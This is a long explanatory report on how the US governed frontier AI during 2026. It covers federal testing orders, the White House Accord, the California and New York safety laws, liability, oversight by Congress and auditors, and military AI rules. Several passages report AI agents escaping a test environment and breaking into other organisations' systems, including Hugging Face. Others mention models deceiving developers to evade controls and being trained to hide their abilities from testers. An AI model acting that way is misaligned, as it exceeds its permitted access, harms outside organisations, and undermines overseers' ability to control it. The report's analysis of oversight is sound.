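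Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what Mythos might do to their industry. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering a requirement that companies share models with the government before release. Technology companies and other White House officials objected to both ideas.

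Hassett's suggestion went far beyond anything Biden had required, because a developer would have needed permission to sell its product. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to a milder form of testing, in which the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, could examine their models for national-security risks before release. Administration officials were therefore arguing about whether to involve more agencies, for how long, and whether companies could refuse.

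### The order Trump cancelled and the order he signed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with the heads of leading AI companies in attendance, but he called it off at the last minute. He said the order could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The order he later signed differed little from the cancelled one. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, though Axios describes the cancelled version as stricter. The one notable change CSIS found from a leaked draft was that the government would get early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Sharing was voluntary in both.

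David Sacks had left his White House post in March but was still advising Trump. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and had kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause against licensing.

Trump signed the new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by attributing America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

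The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. The agencies had to write classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may ask whether its unfinished model is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. A partner might be a power company or a bank, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals had the same tool.

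The review is narrower than Biden's reporting requirement in one respect, because only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the testing centre could still examine it under the older agreements.

Under the clause Sacks and Baasch wanted, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that officials cannot use that part of the order as authority to require a licence, though people often describe it as a ban on licensing. Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and agencies kept their existing powers under other laws.

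CSIS doubted that the order would change the companies' behavior, since most leading developers were already sharing models voluntarily. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether the agencies could do the work. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury has much less expertise in AI than in banking. The paper also pointed out that the order does not explain what happens if testers and developers still disagree after 30 days, so presumably the developer can release the model anyway.

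### The ban on foreign users

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power it already had to control exports of sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had proposed Biden's quarterly reports, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version available to the public. A French engineer working in Chicago would have lost access along with a customer in Paris.

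According to the Brennan Center, BIS apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The new classified tests did not exist yet. The June order had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing them, but that role did not limit the department's separate authority over exports.

The directive had a wider effect than its wording suggests. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the directive forced Anthropic to take both models offline (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Anthropic probably had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality. The ban was brief, and the company later released newer versions of Fable.

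Some people suspected that the ban was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Allies of the administration denied any connection. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ban was a justified emergency measure or a punishment.

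Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. According to Yicai, government officials had to approve some customers one by one. That is close to the preclearance that the June order did not authorise.

### A testing agreement that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it privately with more than ten companies, days after OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

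Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) that the review would not apply to open models. This is odd because a company can cut off access to a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption is easier to defend if dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, as they have so far. The best open models are also Chinese, so a voluntary American review would be unlikely to cover them.

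In September, Johnson described a further, non-public agreement on pre-release testing between the administration and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnson said later events had made the June arrangement outdated. The new agreement may be the August framework or an addition to it, but nobody outside the negotiations can check without the text.

The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for it to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps large companies because they have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*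 reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to hide its abilities, and a detailed hacking test might help hackers. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as which agency decides, how a company can object, and what officials may do if a model fails.

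### The call for a slowdown

The summer's hacking incidents led the heads of several AI companies to call for slower development of frontier models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most insistent. His company also wanted mandatory tests and supported letting the government block dangerous models.

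The executives wanted to slow down together because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. It also reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

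In his 21 September post promising not to "stifle Growth", Trump also rejected the idea of slowing down. He dismissed warnings that "AI is going to kill us" and compared them to environmentalists' warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. He wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". Johnson noted that Trump did not say what would count as going too far or which laws would apply.

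### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Eight days later Trump invited the executives to lunch and signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six of them. The same day he ordered federal agencies to use his preferred name for all AI, "super intelligence". The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with the federal centre, did not sign.

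Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways".
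2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

If a new model breaks out of its test environment, the first layer should detect this, and the second should make sure engineers repair the weakness. If they don't, the auditor should notice and the directors should insist on the repair. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public, or to postpone the model's release.

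The Accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

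External audits could still be valuable. Investors find financial audits useful, even though the audited company pays for those too. But the law sets standards for financial auditors and requires listed companies to publish their opinions. Under the Accord, each AI company chooses its own auditor, and the companies will write the standards themselves.

At first the Accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company promised that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.

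The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their promise about directors is weaker. The White House said each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish an audit.

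### The testing centre and the White House

The federal testing centre changed its name for the second time that autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match Trump's new term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre on an acting basis. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

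The Associated Press reported these details on 8 November in an article carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's ties to the White House had also become closer, with its officials recently asked to report informally to an office there. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would work under the science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

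The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. But it is hard to quietly overrule a technical agency that publishes its results, so the end of publication may matter more than where its officials work.

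### Light-touch oversight or control by discretion

The table compares the main arrangements that applied to frontier developers during 2026. "Not public" means that the government has not published the answer.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the results | Can the government stop a release? | What happens if a company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the federal testing centre | The centre | The centre and the developer; the centre no longer publishes reports | No | No set penalty |
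| Order of 2 June | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | Officials, who may share results with developers | Not under this order | No penalty in the order |
| Foreign-user ban of 12 June | No test under the order's new process | Not public | Yes, for foreign users | Penalties under export law |
| Unpublished testing agreement | Not public | Not public | Officially voluntary | Not public |
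| Accord of 29 September | The company and an auditor it hires | The company's board | No | No set penalty |

Supporters consider the review a sensible compromise because the government sees dangerous models early, hospitals and banks get time to repair their systems, and developers can keep working on their next model during the review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the administration as working "hand-in-hand" with industry and contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach.

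A 30-day wait also shortens the US lead over China by at most a month, and probably less, because the government's cyber defenders can use the model in the meantime. Voluntary arrangements can change quickly, which is useful when a new model appears every few weeks and Congress is deadlocked.

Critics say officials can demand almost anything of AI companies, even though very little is required by law. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the framework amounts to "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted clear, public rules instead of changing instructions.

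Discretion also rewards well-connected companies. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). No evidence shows that the money affected any decision about a model, and the government restricted OpenAI's release in June as well as Anthropic's. But when the criteria are secret, a company treated harshly cannot show that a rival got better treatment.

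The supporters' description fits the routine arrangements, and the critics' description fits what happened in June, when officials were alarmed. The two are connected, because a company that remembers the Fable ban has a strong reason to cooperate with a test it can legally refuse. That could make the voluntary system work better than one would expect from its text. It also means the amount of oversight depends on how worried the White House is at the time, so a developer planning next year's model cannot know what officials will ask of it.

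## Who can still hold AI companies to account?

As of December 2026, California imposed the strongest legal duties on American frontier developers. Federal officials could examine new models, but mostly under agreements that set no penalty for companies that left. Auditors under the White House Accord would report to each company's own directors.

Holding a company to account requires disclosure, and someone who can judge what it discloses and punish a failure. Any system of accountability therefore raises four questions. The table shows the answers for frontier developers just before Trump revoked Biden's order and almost two years later.

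| Question | Early January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose what? | Companies the Commerce Department surveyed: training plans, security and test results | Large developers under California law: safety frameworks, risk summaries and some serious incidents |
| To whom? | Commerce, in confidence | The public, except for incidents and internal risks, which go to a state office |
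| Who judges it? | Commerce, with no standard for what was safe enough | California's attorney general and the courts, using the company's own framework |
| Who can impose a penalty? | Federal prosecutors, for refusing to answer | California's attorney general, by suing for up to $1 million per violation |

California's law requires companies to disclose less about their plans than Biden's survey did, but it makes much more information public. It also lets the state penalise companies that break their own safety rules, which Biden's order did not.

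### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

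A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 suicides over a year would not meet this definition, because the deaths would be separate incidents.

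SB 53 does not say how low a risk must be, and no official has to approve a company's framework. A company that writes a vague framework therefore makes fewer commitments it could break. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. Only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court and seek a penalty.

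A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company with these duties, while the European Union's maximum of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days. California's penalties can add up if a company commits several violations, but a single one would have little effect on a frontier developer's finances.

Legislators had considered a tougher law. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that they reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped annual outside audits that would have begun in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

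Employees may notice a danger before a regulator does. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only those whose job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Other employees who report a violation can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it may not help an engineer who discovers something dangerous yet legal.

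### An incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026).

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

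It was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company or had just used every available means to complete their task. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may have to investigate thoroughly before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to tell officials that something needs investigating.

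Even a mandatory report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more kinds of incident and let regulators demand details afterwards.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable, but the state could still leave out most ordinary incidents while requiring a report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

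### New York's law begins in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. That version required annual independent audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which Hochul signed in March 2026, contains neither rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

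New York's revised law closely resembles California's SB 53, but it requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. New York also dropped its special protections for whistleblowers.

New York's regulator has more power than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write additional reporting rules and charge large developers for its operating costs. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) requires those developers to register and disclose certain owners, and lets the office fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to do so.

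The office is still small and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act themselves, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

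Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the general approach, in which the state lets companies design their own precautions and gathers evidence for later laws. It argues that rules written too early may be useless, but waiting leaves the public exposed. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

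### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators rewrote the moratorium so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Some Republicans still objected, partly because it threatened state laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

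Trump then tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made some federal funding depend on whether a state has "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

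Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) warned that the order could deprive people of affordable internet access, because it threatens money from a federal broadband programme. The threat applies to funds left over after states have paid for building networks, so the harm may be smaller than the warning suggests. The threat could still make a poor state reluctant to pass an AI law.

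An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The government can argue that a state is interfering with commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected pig farmers across the country.

Early lawsuits over state AI laws challenged statutes other than SB 53. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. The next month the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislature replaced that law in May, before the court had decided whether it was valid.

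Congress could settle the matter by passing a preemption law, as the White House urged in March. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and preempt state laws on AI model development for three years. No member had introduced it by early December.

### One national rule or many state rules

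A single national rule has advantages. A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so if one state required a design change, the whole country would probably get it, including people who cannot vote in that state. Fifty sets of rules would also be hardest on small companies, which cannot afford many lawyers.

National security strengthens this argument. A state regulator usually cannot see classified intelligence about a foreign cyber threat and would struggle to hire experts on nuclear weapons. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle such matters. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, also told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better.

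These are good reasons for Congress to pass a strong AI law, but much weaker reasons to block state laws before it does. If a court struck down SB 53 now, no federal law would require the same companies to publish a safety framework. Human Rights Watch expects the administration's approach to leave a "regulatory vacuum".

The frontier laws also conflict less than Trump's order suggests. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Cooley thinks companies can comply with both laws through one coordinated programme. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if one exists. SB 53 also bars California's cities from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. The complaint about conflicting laws is more convincing for the many state bills on subjects such as hiring, health care and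 chatbots.

Some conservatives support the states' approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What the states must prove in court

States can also sue AI companies under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

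Consumer-protection laws vary by state, but to prove deception, an attorney general generally has to show that a company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead customers about something important. The state usually does not have to prove that a particular customer believed the claim and was harmed as a result.

Families face a harder task because parents who sue over a child's death normally have to prove that a defect in the chatbot, or the company's carelessness, caused it. The company can point to other possible causes, and it often holds the conversation records that might settle the question.

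California's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. To win on that claim, the state will probably have to show that OpenAI should have anticipated such an attack and that reasonable precautions would have prevented it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May, which helps the state's case. The company can answer that its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

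The case could reveal a good deal even if California loses. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta had already served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. In a lawsuit, the state can also question engineers and executives under oath. However, a judge may seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before a trial makes the evidence public.

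### Can liability keep AI safe?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's idea that liability is the best guarantee of safety is attractive. A company knows its product better than any official does, and having to pay for the damage it causes gives it a reason to find the right precautions without waiting for a regulator's permission.

According to Johnson, Obama objected that the country does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies that way. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous practice, but it usually acts after someone has been hurt, and the case may take years. By then the company may have replaced the model several times.

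Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $20 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution prevents $50 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth the money. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $5 billion. A company that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

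Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help with harms an insurer can afford to cover, because the insurer would have a reason to demand precautions, but no insurer could cover a $5 trillion disaster.

Liability also works poorly for small, widespread harms. If AI-written scams cost a million people $30 each, the losses total $30 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $30. A victim would also struggle to prove which company's model wrote the message. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people, so Bessent's approach depends partly on states keeping the power and money to do it.

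Liability could still give voluntary promises legal weight. McDermott warns that the federal government's voluntary framework for testing models could become a "standard of care", the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. A developer that ignored the framework might then find it harder to defend itself. A company that publicly promised to follow the Accord but secretly did not could also face a claim that it misled its customers.

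### What Congress can find out

Congress can require companies and officials to hand over documents and testify, but the majority party largely controls that power. Members who wrote to OpenAI demanding key records after the break-in got little, according to Mission Local. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats against 44, with a few races still undecided.

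WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on congressional investigations, expects many hearings and subpoenas. It thinks committees will ask how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China and whether staff changes have affected the federal testing centre's independence. They will probably also ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

A subpoena could show whether executives ignored a warning from their own engineers. It could also reveal the text of the administration's unpublished testing agreement. But it cannot produce results for tests that were never run, and legislators may need outside experts to understand the results that exist.

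If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is part of the administration that Congress may be investigating. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which may take months or years. It cannot fine a company for building an unsafe model without first passing a law that allows fines.

The election makes investigation much more likely, but passing strong AI legislation will still be difficult. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats are five votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate to override him.

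### What an outside auditor can see

An auditor can examine records and systems that a company would not publish. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual AI audits by outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, now says SB 1047 would have covered the summer's break-in.

The terms of access limited what the investigation of that break-in could cover. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, study what its agents had done. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

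Their report could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than it could explain the company's own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Still, the researchers published much that no law had required OpenAI to disclose.

Even a mandatory audit can be narrow. An early version of SB 53 would have had auditors check whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to another analysis by the California Assembly. An auditor could therefore have given a perfect score to a company that followed a weak protocol. The legislature also planned to delay the requirement because there were too few AI auditors.

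A stronger law would let auditors choose what to examine and require them to send serious findings to a regulator as well as to the company's directors. It would also stop companies from dismissing auditors for reporting bad findings. California legislators introduced new bills on independent oversight of frontier developers in December 2026, according to Newsweek.

### Donations and conflicts of interest

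The Straits Times reported that AI executives and investors, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the committee aligned with Trump. Google, SpaceX and Meta were among the listed sponsors of a White House event for a new government AI tool, held the day Trump signed the Accord with their leaders.

AI companies and their employees have also given money to people who want more oversight. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener's campaign for Congress.

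Human Rights Watch criticised the administration for putting an industry leader with "a personal interest in deregulation" in charge of its AI policy. This evidently refers to David Sacks, a technology investor. The White House had given Sacks an ethics waiver in 2025, after finding that his remaining AI investments were too small to be likely to affect his work.

Experts also move between AI companies and the organizations that study or regulate them. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its contributors now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models well, but disclosure lets readers take them into account.

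None of these payments or jobs proves that anyone changed a decision in return. Federal records show who gave money to a political committee, but not what donors and officials said to each other. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom.

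## How have the rules for military AI changed?

The rules on how civilian agencies use AI do not cover national security systems, so the armed forces have separate safeguards. At the end of 2024, the most important of these were a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, an independent office that oversees weapons testing, and a presidential memorandum that banned some uses of AI. By December 2026, Trump had cancelled the memorandum and ordered an update of the directive, and the testing office had lost about half its civilian posts.

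In the military, security is a reason for care as well as speed, because soldiers may die if a weapon arrives late or mistakes them for the enemy.

### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches it on. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each shot.

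The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers a weapon from design to use in combat. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a ship's guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

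On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has published.

An update could make the directive stronger. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself, which would bring more AI under the rules. But Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the dangers. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, which could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces.

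The Pentagon will soon have many more such weapons to review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress has to authorise the command, but the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

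### The list of banned uses

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. An accompanying framework banned military and intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human control from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff.

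Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", so the list of banned uses no longer applies. Much of what it banned is still illegal or contrary to other policies. Trump's memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the rescinded rule on casualty estimates specified what officials had to do before relying on a particular kind of software. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

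Trump kept a role for testing. He told officials to write standard methods for evaluating military AI and to issue a new policy for national security systems that resembles the civilian rules where appropriate. That policy could be strict, but he also ordered a classified annex, and the public cannot judge what the annex allows.

Trump justified the change by arguing that earlier administrations had slowed the military with "undue bureaucracy" while America's competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed.

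### Cuts to the testing office

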